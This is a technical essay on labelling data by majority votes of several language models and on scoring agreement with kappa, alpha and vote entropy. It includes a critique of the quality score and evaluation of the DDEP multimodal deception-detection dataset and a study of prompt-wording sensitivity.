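# Labelling multimodal data by the votes of several language models, and scoring the quality of the labels

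## How votes are counted and agreement is measured

A label is a category or value attached to an item of data, such as "fear" for a video clip or "sports" for a news story. Engineers use labelled data to train and test AI models, and social scientists use it to count things, such as how often newspapers describe a protest as violent. For a long time people did most of this labelling by hand. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) point out in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* that hand labelling is expensive and slow, and that two people will often label the same item differently. It also becomes impractical once a dataset is large enough.

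Dataset builders now ask several AI models the same question, often in several wordings, and keep the answer that gets the most votes. The models and prompts used to produce the votes are called the panel. Builders usually score each label by how far the panel agreed on it, and send doubtful items to a stronger model or a person. Some fairly old arithmetic determines whether this score is evidence that the label is right.

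### From a prompt to a label

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It can therefore label data by completing text. If the text ends with a request to classify a student's goal as specific or vague, the most likely next word is one of those two, and that word is the label. Fang and colleagues caution that the most likely continuation may not be the correct label.

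The researcher normally begins with a codebook, which defines each label and gives examples. In one codebook from educational research, the goal "Prepare for the tutorial" scores 0 for specificity, while a goal that names the Friday class and all five assigned articles scores 2. The codebook goes into the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions for the whole job, and each item goes into a user prompt. Prompts can also be very short. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models pairs of sentences and told them to reply with one word for how the two were related: "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction".

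Pictures, sound and video go through much the same process. A multimodal model, which takes in more than one kind of input, converts image patches, audio slices or video frames into the same kind of numerical vectors it uses for words, then produces a label as text. The model can only label the input it receives, so if the software passes on one frame per second, it may miss a half-second flinch.

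### Models, prompts and repeated runs

Eight votes on a clip might come from eight models, from one model with eight prompts, or from one model and prompt run eight times. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as a human coder who follows a codebook, and measures reliability separately across models, across prompts, and across repeated runs of the same model and prompt.

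Repeated runs of the same model usually vary least. A model picks each token based on computed probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature zero the model should always pick the most likely token, "at least theoretically" (*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, 2025), and in practice it nearly always does. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), an astronomy pilot that used a model as judge, reran an identical setup twice at temperature zero. The reruns matched on 96.7% and 93.3% of the outcome labels.

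When the researchers in the same pilot reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, kappa for agreement on the outcome labels fell to 0.68, compared with 0.95 and 0.91 for the reruns. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They then replaced the label names with neutral codes and kept the definitions word for word. Kappa fell to 0.57 and the model never used the code for "posed but open", so some of its labelling had depended on what the names suggested, regardless of the definitions.

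Models also differ from one another, but in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026), those from the same family mostly gave similar answers. Camuffo and colleagues found that, across tasks typical of business-strategy research, choices such as the prompt's phrasing or the model could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points. A shift at the upper end of that range would reverse most findings.

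### The jury theorem

A majority vote can be more accurate than any of its voters. For example, if three voters choose between two labels, and each has a 70% chance of being right independently of the others, all three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With nine such voters, it is right 90.1% of the time.

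This is the Condorcet jury theorem, after the French mathematician who published it in 1785. For an odd number N of voters, each right with probability p, the chance of a correct majority is

P(N) = Σ C(N, h) · p^h · (1 − p)^(N − h), summed from h = (N + 1)/2 up to N,

where C(N, h) counts the ways to choose which h voters are right. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, note how fast this climbs: at p = 0.8, thirteen voters already pass 99%. It falls just as readily. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, three voters manage 35.2% and nine about 27%, and adding still more voters pushes the figure towards zero.

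Under the same assumptions, the size of the majority determines how likely the winning label is to be right. If both labels are equally likely beforehand, each vote for a label multiplies the odds in its favour by p/(1 − p), and each vote against it divides them by the same amount. At p = 0.7, a label that wins 5 to 4 is right 70% of the time, the same as a label chosen by a single voter, while one that wins 9 to 0 is right more than 99.9% of the time. Treating a unanimous vote as near-certain relies on this calculation.

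It needs two assumptions, one of which is that voters do better than chance. For two labels, that means being right more than half the time. With seven emotions to choose from, a voter who is right 40% of the time is well above chance, and the right answer may still get the most votes if the wrong votes are spread across the other emotions. But it may not get more than half of the votes, and then a strict majority vote returns no label.

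The other assumption is that errors are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that common causes correlate votes even when no voter influences another, so models that never see each other's answers can still make correlated errors. Human jurors hear the same witnesses and share a language and its concepts. Models on a panel are given the same blurry clip and the same codebook, and they learned from overlapping data. In Kohli's measurements, nine models were worth about two independent votes.

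A made-up example shows how much a common cause of error can lower accuracy. Suppose 80% of clips are easy, and each voter gets those right 80% of the time. The other 20% are misleading (an actor laughing in terror, say), and each voter gets those right only 30% of the time. Each voter is still right 70% of the time overall, as before. But the majority vote of nine is now right about 80% of the time instead of 90.1%, because the nine get nearly all the easy clips right and about nine in ten of the misleading ones wrong. A thousand voters would do no better than 80%, because they would get practically every misleading clip wrong, by about 700 votes to 300.

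### Agreement over a whole dataset

The raw share of items on which two labellers agree flatters them, since some agreement comes by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae),

where Ao is the observed agreement and Ae is the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance if each kept to their usual proportions of labels. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, work through a case with 100 utterances, which two coders sort into statements and requests for information. Both say "statement" on 20 and both say "request" on 50, so Ao is 0.70. One coder uses "statement" 30% of the time and the other 40%, which gives Ae = 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54. Kappa is then 0.16/0.46, or about 0.35. Seventy per cent agreement sounds decent; 0.35 is poor.

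Skewed data widens the gap. If 95% of the utterances are statements, two coders who guess in those proportions agree 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than guessing. Many video collections are similarly skewed, with nearly every clip labelled "neutral".

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two labellers, and Fleiss' kappa extends this to more than two. Both require each labeller to put each item in a single category. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) explains this limit and proposes a version of kappa without it. Measuring agreement on a clip that shows both fear and surprise requires something like this version.

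Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Do / De,

with Do the observed disagreement and De the disagreement that chance would produce. In an example from Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, two observers, Meg and Owen, mark ten items 0 or 1 and differ on four of them, so Do is 0.40. Their 20 marks contain fourteen 0s and six 1s, and two marks drawn at random from that pool differ 44.2% of the time. Alpha is 1 − 0.400/0.442, which is 0.095. Meg and Owen agree on six items out of ten and have shown almost nothing.

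Studies that use panels of models tend to report alpha because it works with any number of labellers and with missing labels, which occur because models sometimes refuse an item or return an unusable answer. Krippendorff also gives a table of four observers and twelve items, with 7 of the 48 values missing. Alpha for this table is 0.743 if the values are treated as plain categories, and 0.849 if they are treated as points on a numerical scale, where a 2 against a 3 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 4. A reported alpha is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version it is.

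### Disagreement on a single item

Kappa and alpha describe a whole dataset. Neither can pick out the clip that someone should look at again, and for that a builder needs a number for each item. The simplest is the vote share, the fraction of votes that went to the winning label. Vote entropy also takes account of how the losing votes fell:

H = −Σ p(k) · log₂ p(k),

where p(k) is the share of votes for label k, and the sum runs over the labels that got any votes. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Take four models with two prompts each, so eight votes per clip:

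| Split of eight votes | Vote share | Vote entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 7 to 1 | 87.5% | 0.54 |
| 6 to 2 | 75% | 0.81 |
| 6 to 1 to 1 | 75% | 1.06 |
| 4 to 4 | 50% | 1 |

For the 6 to 2 split, the entropy is 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.81. If the two dissenting models also disagree with each other, the entropy rises but the majority's vote share stays the same.

Neither number records which models cast the minority votes. Two minority votes could come from one model that reads the clip differently under both prompts, or from two models that changed their answers when the wording changed. In the first case, the model might be one that can process the soundtrack properly. In the second, the prompt is probably badly worded. A builder who stores only the entropy cannot tell which case occurred.

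Some studies use other per-item scores. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) ran 64 prompts per model on each text and measured the spread of the labels with Gini impurity, which for two labels ranges from 0, when all the prompts agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. Texts that people found ambiguous often had higher scores. This is some evidence that disagreement within a panel reflects real difficulty, though the strength and even the direction of the link varied by model. A researcher can also ask a model to rate its own confidence. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* reports one run in which these ratings helped to find the problem items and another in which they were overconfident and did not help.

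Item scores can mislead too, because they can be perfect even when the labels give no evidence that the panel can tell one clip from another. If a panel labels every clip "neutral", each clip has a perfect vote share and an entropy of zero. Alpha for the same data is 1 − 0/0, which is undefined, because the labels never vary. It therefore makes sense to compute both item scores and alpha.

### Unanimous and wrong

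All of these measures assess reliability (whether labelling gives the same answer again), not validity (whether the answer is right). Validity requires reliability, since at least one labeller must be wrong when they contradict each other, but labellers can also agree on a wrong answer. Artstein and Poesio compare this to two witnesses who share a prejudice and give matching but false accounts.

Kohli reports that the nine models, from seven developers, gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 sentence pairs. That answer was wrong on 29, about one in eleven. All 319 pairs have a vote share of 100% and an entropy of zero, so nothing in the votes distinguishes the 29 wrong answers from the 290 correct ones. Independent voters of the same accuracy would almost never have agreed unanimously on a wrong answer.

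Agreement between prompts can also hide low accuracy. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026), some prompts with low accuracy still agreed with other prompts up to 71% of the time. Dropping the prompts that disagree most with the rest could therefore easily leave a bad one in use.

Labels with high overall accuracy can still bias a study if the errors lean in one direction. Camuffo and colleagues cite a proof by Ludwig and colleagues that even small labelling errors can bias a statistical estimate when the errors are related to what is being studied. Suppose a panel is 95% accurate on emotions but labels older faces as angry a little too often. A study of anger and age that uses those labels will find a pattern created by the labelling errors, and rerunning the panel will reproduce it.

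Catching any of this requires comparing the panel with reference labels, which usually come from people and can themselves be questioned. The correct answers in Kohli's test were the majority votes of 100 human annotators on each sentence pair, and *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* suggests that accuracy against human labels is better read as agreement between annotators. If 55 of the 100 people chose "neutral" for a pair and the panel chose "entailment", the panel counts as wrong, as do the 45 people who didn't choose "neutral".

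## The DDEP dataset: several models, several prompts and a quality score

*Dynamic Emotion and Personality Profiling for Multimodal Deception Detection* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a panel of four AI models to label the emotions and personality that people show while answering an interviewer's questions. Some of the answers are lies, and the team that filmed the interviews knows which. The resulting dataset, DDEP, uses nearly every technique that dataset builders have: several models, several prompts, a majority vote, a quality score for each clip, and routing of doubtful clips to a stronger model or a person. Unlike most such datasets, DDEP also has a record of who lied that the models did not produce, so readers can check part of the result against it.

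### The interviews

The clips come from an older dataset, *MDPE* (Cai, Liang and colleagues, 2024), which contains videos of 193 native Chinese speakers each answering 24 questions. Before the interview, a coordinator picked nine questions at random and told the participant to lie on those and tell the truth on the other 15. The interviewer, who had training in spotting lies, did not know which nine. Participants who fooled the interviewer on five or six lies earned one and a half times the base payment, and those who did so on seven or more earned double. Most fooled the interviewer on three to six lies. The dataset has 1,737 lies and 2,895 truthful answers.

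Cai and colleagues also gave participants a 60-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). In a separate session, participants watched 16 short videos chosen to evoke particular emotions and rated how strongly they had felt each of eight emotions. These measures describe the person, so all 24 of a person's answers carry the same personality scores and emotional profile.

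Such information can do little to help detect lies. Everyone in MDPE lies on exactly nine of 24 answers, so knowing that someone is anxious or outgoing doesn't, by itself, help identify which answers are lies. It can help only in combination with something that changes between answers, for instance if outgoing people go quiet when they lie and shy people don't. In Cai and colleagues' tests, a detector that combined face, voice and words was right on 64.45% of test answers without personality or emotion information, and on 64.00% with it. Calling every answer truthful would have scored 60%, because three of each person's five test answers were truthful.

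Zheng and colleagues therefore label each clip separately, which is sensible. A person can be relaxed on one question and frightened on the next, and labels that vary between answers might also vary with whether the person is lying.

### From votes to experts

Four models label the data in the first round. GPT-4o, from OpenAI, is a general-purpose model, and Llama 3, from Meta, works on text. VideoLLaMA 3 takes video, and Qwen2-Audio takes sound. All four date from 2024 or early 2025 and are well behind the best models of late 2026. Each model gets several differently worded prompts, and each answer counts as a vote. Zheng and colleagues print two of the prompts.

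A clip can show several emotions at once, so each emotion needs its own majority. Suppose four models with two prompts each give eight votes, of which six include fear, five include surprise and three include sadness. The clip is labelled with fear and surprise, because each is in more than half of the votes. Personality is stricter, because a clip can get only one personality label. If the options are the five traits in MDPE's questionnaire and the eight votes split 4 to 2 to 1 to 1, no trait has more than half and the clip gets no personality label.

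Each clip then receives a quality score. A multimodal model relabels the clips with poor scores, and five human experts label any clips still in doubt. Agreement among the experts was high for judgements of this kind, with a kappa of 0.85.

Zheng and colleagues do not report how many clips each stage settled, so the 0.85 is hard to use. For example, the vote might settle 80% of clips with 85% accuracy, the multimodal model 15% with 80% accuracy, and the experts the last 5% with 95% accuracy. The whole dataset would then be about 85% accurate, and replacing the experts with infallible ones would raise that by only a quarter of a percentage point. The agreement among the experts describes only the few clips they saw, while in this example the quality of the dataset depends mostly on the vote.

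The 0.85 would mean even less if the experts saw the models' labels before giving their own. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment on this with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations of subjective material. Annotators who saw a model's suggestion often adopted it, and their labels as a group moved towards the model's. They were more confident than annotators without suggestions, but no faster. If five experts all start from the same suggestion, some of their agreement will come from it.

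### The quality score, term by term

The score that decides which clips go further is

S = a₁ · κ + a₂ · H + a₃ · c,

where κ is kappa, H is the entropy of the votes, c is the confidence that the models state in their own answers, and a₁, a₂ and a₃ are weights. Zheng and colleagues give neither the weights nor the threshold that a clip has to reach. The conference's online record for Zheng and colleagues lists the paper and a checklist, with no code or data from which a reader could recover them.

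Kappa is the oddest of the three terms because it compares two labellers over many items, while the score requires a value for a single clip. The paper does not define this value, and there are at least three possible definitions, which behave quite differently.

Kappa might be a single value for the whole dataset. In that case it cannot help separate good clips from bad, because it adds the same constant to every clip's score, which has the same effect as moving the threshold.

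For emotions, a builder could instead compute kappa inside one clip, treating each possible emotion as a separate yes-or-no decision. Suppose there are eight emotions, and one model answers "fear" while another answers "fear and surprise". They agree on seven of the eight decisions, so observed agreement is 0.875. Agreement expected by chance is 1/8 × 2/8 + 7/8 × 6/8, or 0.6875, so kappa is 0.1875/0.3125 = 0.6. This is a reasonable measure of overlap between two multi-label answers. Kappa is much less useful for personality, where each model picks one trait of five. It is 1 if the two models match and −0.25 if they don't, so the chance correction adds nothing.

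The remaining option is to use all the votes at once. Let Aᵢ be the share of pairs of votes on clip i that match, and Ae the share that would match by chance across the dataset. Then

κᵢ = (Aᵢ − Ae) / (1 − Ae),

and the average of κᵢ over all clips is Fleiss' kappa. Eight votes make 28 pairs. In a 6 to 2 split, 15 + 1 = 16 of the pairs match, so Aᵢ is 0.57, and with a chance agreement of 0.3, κᵢ is 0.39. A unanimous clip gets 1.

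The sign of the entropy term is a more serious fault. Kappa and stated confidence rise when a label looks more trustworthy, but entropy rises when the votes scatter. Adding all three with positive weights therefore makes a clip's score rise as the panel's disagreement grows.

With equal weights of one third and a dataset-wide kappa of 0.6, a clip with a unanimous vote (entropy 0) and a stated confidence of 0.9 has S = (0.6 + 0 + 0.9)/3 = 0.50. A clip that splits 6 to 2 (entropy 0.81) with a confidence of 0.8 has S = (0.6 + 0.81 + 0.8)/3 = 0.74. If the threshold is 0.6, the panel's label for the split clip would go directly into the dataset, while the unanimous clip would go to re-labelling and perhaps to the experts.

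Replacing the dataset-wide kappa with κᵢ narrows the gap but doesn't fix the formula. The unanimous clip scores (1 + 0 + 0.9)/3 = 0.63, still below the split clip's (0.39 + 0.81 + 0.8)/3 = 0.67.

The difference in scale makes this problem worse, because kappa and confidence cannot exceed 1, while entropy over eight labels can reach 3 bits. A clip whose votes split 5 to 1 to 1 to 1 only just has a majority, and its entropy is 1.55 bits, which in many cases outweighs the other two terms combined.

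Perhaps a₂ is negative, in which case the formula is correct but its notation is unclear and details are missing. Or the software may subtract entropy where the printed formula adds it. Outsiders can't tell without the weights or the code. There is no dispute that higher entropy should lower the score. *CoAnnotating* (2023), which divides labelling work between models and people, sorts items by entropy, leaves the low-entropy items to the model and gives the rest to human annotators.

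The third term, stated confidence, has the right sign but should not be relied on heavily. *CoAnnotating* ranks items by self-reported confidence in one strategy and by entropy in another, and it adds entropy because a closed model's self-reports may not be reliable. With four different models, one model's 0.9 may also mean the same as another's 0.7. A dataset builder would have to check each model's confidence against some clips with reference labels before averaging the scores.

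A corrected score could be quite short:

S′ = b · (1 − H / Hmax) + (1 − b) · c,

where Hmax is the largest entropy the votes could have and b is a weight between 0 and 1. Dividing by Hmax puts both terms on a scale from 0 to 1. Subtracting from 1 makes agreement raise the score. Kappa has gone, because the dataset-wide version does not distinguish between clips and κᵢ is computed from the same vote counts as the entropy, so keeping both would count the same disagreement twice. The table applies the two scores to three invented clips, each with eight votes and eight possible labels, so that Hmax is 3 bits. The weights in each score are equal.

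| Split of eight votes | Kappa (dataset-wide) | Vote entropy (bits) | Stated confidence | S as printed | S′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 6 to 2 | 0.6 | 0.81 | 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 5 to 1 to 1 to 1 | 0.6 | 1.55 | 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.54 |

The sign also affects how to interpret the experts' kappa of 0.85. If the score worked as printed, the experts would tend to get clips on which the models agreed, which are probably the easy ones, so a kappa that high would be unsurprising. If the score worked as intended, the experts got the clips that neither the panel nor the multimodal model could settle, and such high agreement would be remarkable.

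Even S′ measures only the models' agreement and their reported confidence, and models can agree on a wrong answer.

### Voters with different evidence

The jury theorem is about voters who all answer the same question from the same evidence. DDEP's voters have different evidence, because Llama 3 receives the text, VideoLLaMA 3 the visuals and Qwen2-Audio the sound. The survey *Multimodal Large Language Models Meet Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Reasoning* (Shou, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes the cues from different channels as both complementary and conflicting, and lists reliance on text alone as a main limitation of the earlier language-model methods.

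A participant might say "I was at home all evening" with a still face and a shaking voice. If Qwen2-Audio, the only model with access to the voice, answers "fear" under both of its prompts and the other three models answer "neutral" under both of theirs, fear loses by 6 votes to 2. Models that work from different inputs are less likely to make the same mistake for the same reason, but a plain majority vote loses much of this advantage because any cue that exists in only one channel starts out in the minority.

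A builder can split vote entropy into a part that comes from prompt wording and a part that comes from differences between models. The wording part is the entropy of each model's own votes across its prompts, averaged over the four models. The rest of the total comes from differences between models. In the shaking-voice clip, each model gives the same answer to every prompt, so the average is 0 and all 0.81 bits lie between models. In another 6 to 2 split, two models might each answer "fear" to one prompt and "neutral" to the other. Those two models have an entropy of 1 bit each and the others have 0, so the average is 0.5 and only 0.31 bits lie between models. A builder who computes both parts can therefore pick out the shaking-voice clip and send it to somebody who can listen to it.

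Zheng and colleagues gave every vote in the labelling panel the same weight, but their own results with a detector are evidence against doing so. The detector, Rel-DDEP, which they built alongside the dataset, estimates how reliable each clip's text, sound and video are and weights them accordingly. They compared it with four simpler ways of combining the channels. Equal weights did worst, behind even the versions in which one channel dominated, and text was the best channel to rely on. They explain that equal weighting ignores how much each channel contributes, and the same reasoning applies to the panel's votes.

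### Lies: a test with answers from outside

Zheng and colleagues are interested in the emotion labels because they might help a detector catch lies. This part of the evaluation has ground truth, since MDPE's instructions to participants, not the panel, determine whether an answer counts as a lie. If the panel's emotion labels were random noise, they should not help the detector. The test depends on the panel and the experts not knowing which clips were lies when they labelled them.

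The main measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of alleged lies that are lies) and recall (the share of lies the detector finds). For one set of features, F1 on deception rises from 49.9 to 57.6 when clip-level labels replace the person-level information. The full Rel-DDEP system reaches 60.83, which Zheng and colleagues report as 2.53% above the best earlier method.

Accuracy rises much less than the gain of nearly eight points might suggest. For the detector that combines face, voice and words, MDPE reports 64.45% with no personality or emotion information and 64.00% with person-level information, and Zheng and colleagues report 65.12% with clip-level labels. If they kept MDPE's test split of 965 answers, clip-level labels give about 11 more correct answers than person-level information and about six more than no information. Whether they kept it is unclear, because their checklist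 refers readers to a section of the paper for the dataset's size and splits, and that section gives neither.

F1 can rise sharply while accuracy barely changes, even if the detector has learned nothing new. Suppose a test has 600 truthful answers and 400 lies. One detector identifies 80 of the lies and mislabels 40 truthful answers as lies, so its accuracy is 64% and its F1, averaged over truths and lies, is 53. A second detector identifies 170 lies and mislabels 120 truthful answers, so its accuracy is 65% and its F1 is 61. The second may have exactly the same information and simply a lower threshold for calling an answer a lie.

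A measure called AUC avoids this problem. It is the chance that the detector rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random truth, so it doesn't depend on where the cutoff is set, and guessing scores 0.5. The first version of *MDPE* (2024) reports an AUC of 0.675 for the detector that uses face, voice and words, both with and without person-level information, and 0.687 for the best combination it tested. Rel-DDEP reaches 0.702, which is probably a real improvement, but it changes both the labels and the way the channels are combined. When Zheng and colleagues removed the reliability weighting and kept everything else, AUC fell only to 0.699 and F1 to 59.66, which suggests that the weighting was not the main source of the gain.

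Zheng and colleagues appear to have copied their comparison figures for person-level information from MDPE's tables. The accuracy and AUC are identical to the last digit, although they are averages over five runs with random starting points, which a fresh set of runs would hardly ever reproduce exactly. MDPE's tables have no F1 scores, so it is unclear where the 49.9 comes from. On 17 December 2025, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2025) announced that they had fixed MDPE's label files and strongly advised anyone with an earlier copy to download the new one. Zheng and colleagues do not specify which version they used. If they compared new results on the corrected files with old results on the uncorrected ones, some of the difference could come from the corrections.

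The paper's pilot study is harder to make sense of. It compared three set-ups on 200 clips, and they judged 32, 85 and 141 correctly. Each clip is either a lie or the truth, so flipping a coin would get about 100 right, and the chance of it getting as few as 32 is far below one in a billion billion. Calling every clip truthful would get about 125 right if the clips had the same mix of lies and truths as MDPE. Reversing every answer from the worst set-up would give 168 correct, more than the best set-up's 141, so something other than ignorance must explain its low score. The researchers may have counted refusals or vague replies as wrong, or picked clips they knew to be difficult. Either would make the rise from 32 to 141 a poor guide to how much the labels help.

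Even without the pilot, there is some evidence that clip-level labels carry information about lying, but this doesn't show that they are correct as emotion labels. The panel might answer "fear" whenever somebody hesitates, whether or not they are afraid. If hesitation is more common in lies, as it may well be, the label would help the detector even when it was wrong about the emotion. GPT-4o's labels might also reflect its overall judgement of how plausible an answer sounds. A deception test can't distinguish these possibilities from correct emotion labelling, because it measures only whether the labels vary with lying.

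Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether MDPE's participants really lied when told to, even after going over the questions with them. They had also encouraged participants to mix some truth into the lies. Label errors of this kind lower the scores of all detectors, but they should not favour clip-level labels over person-level ones.

### Emotions and personality: a test against the panel's own labels

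Zheng and colleagues report larger F1 gains on the other two tasks, 2.66% on emotion and 9.30% on personality. The reference labels for these tasks are DDEP's own, and most or all of them may come from the models, so the test measures how well a detector has learned to reproduce the pipeline's output.

Suppose the pipeline correctly labels whether a person is afraid in 80% of clips. Tested against those labels, a detector that recognises fear perfectly would score 80%, while a detector that had learned all of the pipeline's mistakes would score 100%. The better detector might well have the lower score.

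*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* shows how large such an effect can be. Models' F1 scores were much higher against labels from people who had seen model suggestions than against labels from people who had worked alone, by as much as 0.56 on some labels (on a scale from 0 to 1). People had at least approved the suggested labels, whereas clips that DDEP accepted on the vote alone would not have had even that much human review.

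A detector can't learn labels that are pure noise, so emotion and personality scores well above guessing mean that the pipeline labels similar clips in similar ways, which is a kind of reliability. But a detector can learn systematic mistakes as easily as correct labels, and maybe more easily if the panel relies on something simple like loud speech.

The personality scores look uneven in another way. Rel-DDEP has an accuracy of 85.93% but an F1 of only 49.90. A gap that wide usually means that some labels are much more common than others, or that accuracy counts each trait the detector correctly leaves out as a success. In either case, the accuracy overstates how well the detector works.

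It is also unclear what a correct personality label for a single clip would be. Psychologists generally use "personality" for traits that stay fairly stable, which is why MDPE measures them once with a questionnaire. A label that changes from one answer to the next must describe something else, perhaps the impression a person gives at that moment. People could agree or disagree about that impression, and it could be useful for catching lies. But the panel's personality labels can't be right or wrong unless somebody defines what they describe.

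Other researchers have tested model-made emotion labels without this circularity. In *MELT*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o relabel lines of dialogue from the sitcom *Friends* for less than ten dollars. The model received each line's words, speaker, season and episode, but not the audio. It changed about 46% of the existing labels, which came from majority votes among three human annotators. Jing and colleagues wanted to know which labels were better, so they could not judge the new ones against the old and ran two other checks instead.

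Twenty people watched clips and chose between the old and new labels without knowing which was which. Overall they preferred GPT-4o's, and for anger and surprise more than 70% did. For fear and sadness they tended to prefer the old labels, a weakness that a test against the new labels could not have shown. Jing and colleagues also trained speech-emotion detectors on each set of labels and tested them on four other datasets. Training on the new labels usually gave better results. On RAVDESS, one detector's accuracy rose from 17% to 23%, with seven emotions to choose from, while results on TESS were mixed. These scores are low and the preference test is small, but GPT-4o had no part in labelling the four other datasets, so an improvement on them can't come from copying its mistakes.

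Zheng and colleagues report no comparison between the labels that the pipeline accepted automatically and labels from people. The most direct check would be to give a random sample of accepted clips to annotators who had not seen the panel's answers. MDPE also allows easier checks. For example, all 193 participants filled in the personality questionnaire, so one could test whether people whose clips the panel mostly labels "extraversion" also scored higher on extraversion. A clip label and a trait may be different things, so the agreement would not have to be perfect, but if there were no relationship at all, it would be hard to claim that the clip labels describe personality.

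There are 3,088 recordings from the sessions with the short videos, each with the participant's own ratings of eight emotions. Running the same panel on those recordings would allow its emotion labels to be compared with what people reported feeling. Cai and colleagues warn that such ratings are subjective and that people differ in how they perceive their emotions. The panel might also label emotions more accurately for somebody watching a sad film than for somebody who is lying to an interviewer and has a reason to hide what they feel.

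## Voting across reworded prompts

Some of the votes in DDEP's panel came from asking each model the same question in several wordings. This is the easiest way to enlarge a panel, since a new wording takes a minute to write, while a new model may need another account or a bigger server. The value of the extra votes depends on how much wording alone changes the labels and which errors voting across wordings can remove.

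### Twenty ways to ask for one label

For *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Jingyuan Liu wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning for each of two tasks. Ten were formal and ten were conversational. Two small models, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, answered all of them at temperature zero. The label names and the formatting stayed the same, so nearly all changes in the answers came from the wording.

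One task uses 500 questions from the TREC dataset. The model classifies each question by whether its answer is a number, a location, a person, a description, an entity or an abbreviation. For example, the answer to "Who wrote Hamlet?" is a person. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 0.546 (273 correct answers) with the worst prompt to 0.808 (404) with the best. Llama's ranged from 0.392 to 0.756. The paper's introduction instead gives a range of 0.61 to 0.90, which does not match its results table.

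The best prompt for GPT-4o mini began "Examine the meaning of the question and identify the type of answer", and the worst began "If someone asks the following question, what kind of answer are they expecting". Few people would guess from the wording that the two differ by 131 questions. Formal prompts did slightly better on average (0.737 against 0.699), but they ranged from 0.628 to 0.808, so formality isn't a reliable guide to choosing a prompt.

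An accurate prompt can still give unstable labels. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) tested Llama 3 70B on clinical data and measured each candidate prompt's accuracy and how often its labels flipped across three paraphrases. Prompts with similar accuracy had very different flip rates.

Liu uses the name inter-prompt reliability for the stability of labels under rewording, and measures it with pairwise agreement:

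A(i, j) = (items that prompts i and j label the same) / (all items).

Twenty prompts make 190 pairs, and Liu reports the mean and standard deviation of agreement across them. Unlike kappa, this measure does not correct for chance. On TREC the mean for GPT-4o mini was 0.71, so two researchers who each wrote a sensible prompt would, on average, get different labels for 29% of the questions.

### Is fact-checking more stable?

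The other task uses 1,200 statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, 200 for each of six ratings from "true" down to "pants on fire". Wording seemed to hardly matter, as GPT-4o mini's scores ranged only from 0.755 to 0.770 across the 20 prompts. Liu concludes that a model is more consistent when it can rely on facts from its training than when it has to interpret a question, but that relying on those facts can also make it consistently wrong.

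But the scores measure closeness rather than accuracy, so a rating one step away from the right one gets most of the credit. If the six ratings are evenly spaced, a labeller who answers "half true" every time scores 0.70, because the average distance from the right rating is 1.5 steps out of a possible 5. Llama averaged 0.709 and GPT-4o mini averaged 0.763.

When Liu counted only exact matches, accuracy fell to about 30%, and agreement between two prompts ranged from 0.46 to 0.71. The best-matched pairs on PolitiFact therefore agreed only about as often as an average pair on TREC. The standard deviation over pairs was smaller for PolitiFact, at 0.05 to 0.06 compared with more than 0.1, but this only means that all pairs of prompts disagreed to a similar extent. If every pair agreed on half the statements, the standard deviation would be zero, and the labels would still depend heavily on who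 wrote the prompt.

### Voting over k prompts

Liu's remedy is to run k of the prompts and combine their answers by vote. On TREC, the mean agreement between two votes from GPT-4o mini rose from 0.71 for single prompts to about 0.9 for votes over five prompts and 0.95 for votes over ten. The spread in agreement across pairs of votes had already dropped sharply at k = 3.

Some of this rise may come from how the study chose the sets of prompts, which Liu does not describe. If it drew two sets of ten at random from the same pool of 20, they would share five prompts on average (10 × 10/20), and those five would cast identical votes in both sets. If a question were so ambiguous that each wording effectively picked one of two labels at random, two sets of ten with no prompts in common would agree half the time. Two sets with five in common would agree about 66% of the time, although neither would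 be more reliable. The overlap also grows with k. Two sets of five share only 1.25 prompts on average, so the rise to 0.9 is probably mostly real, but the last step to 0.95 is more doubtful. Splitting the 20 prompts into two separate halves and comparing their votes would avoid the problem. It would still test only one person's wordings, and Liu expects that prompts by several researchers would vary more.

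Even with the overlap removed, high agreement would show only that the vote is a good estimate of the answer the model gives most often across wordings, and that answer can be wrong. Suppose 14 of the 20 prompts lead a model to label "What does NASA stand for?" as a request for a description, when the reference label is "abbreviation". Voting then makes the label more reproducible but less accurate. A single prompt picked at random gives the right label 30% of the time, while a random set of ten produces a majority for it less than 1% of the time.

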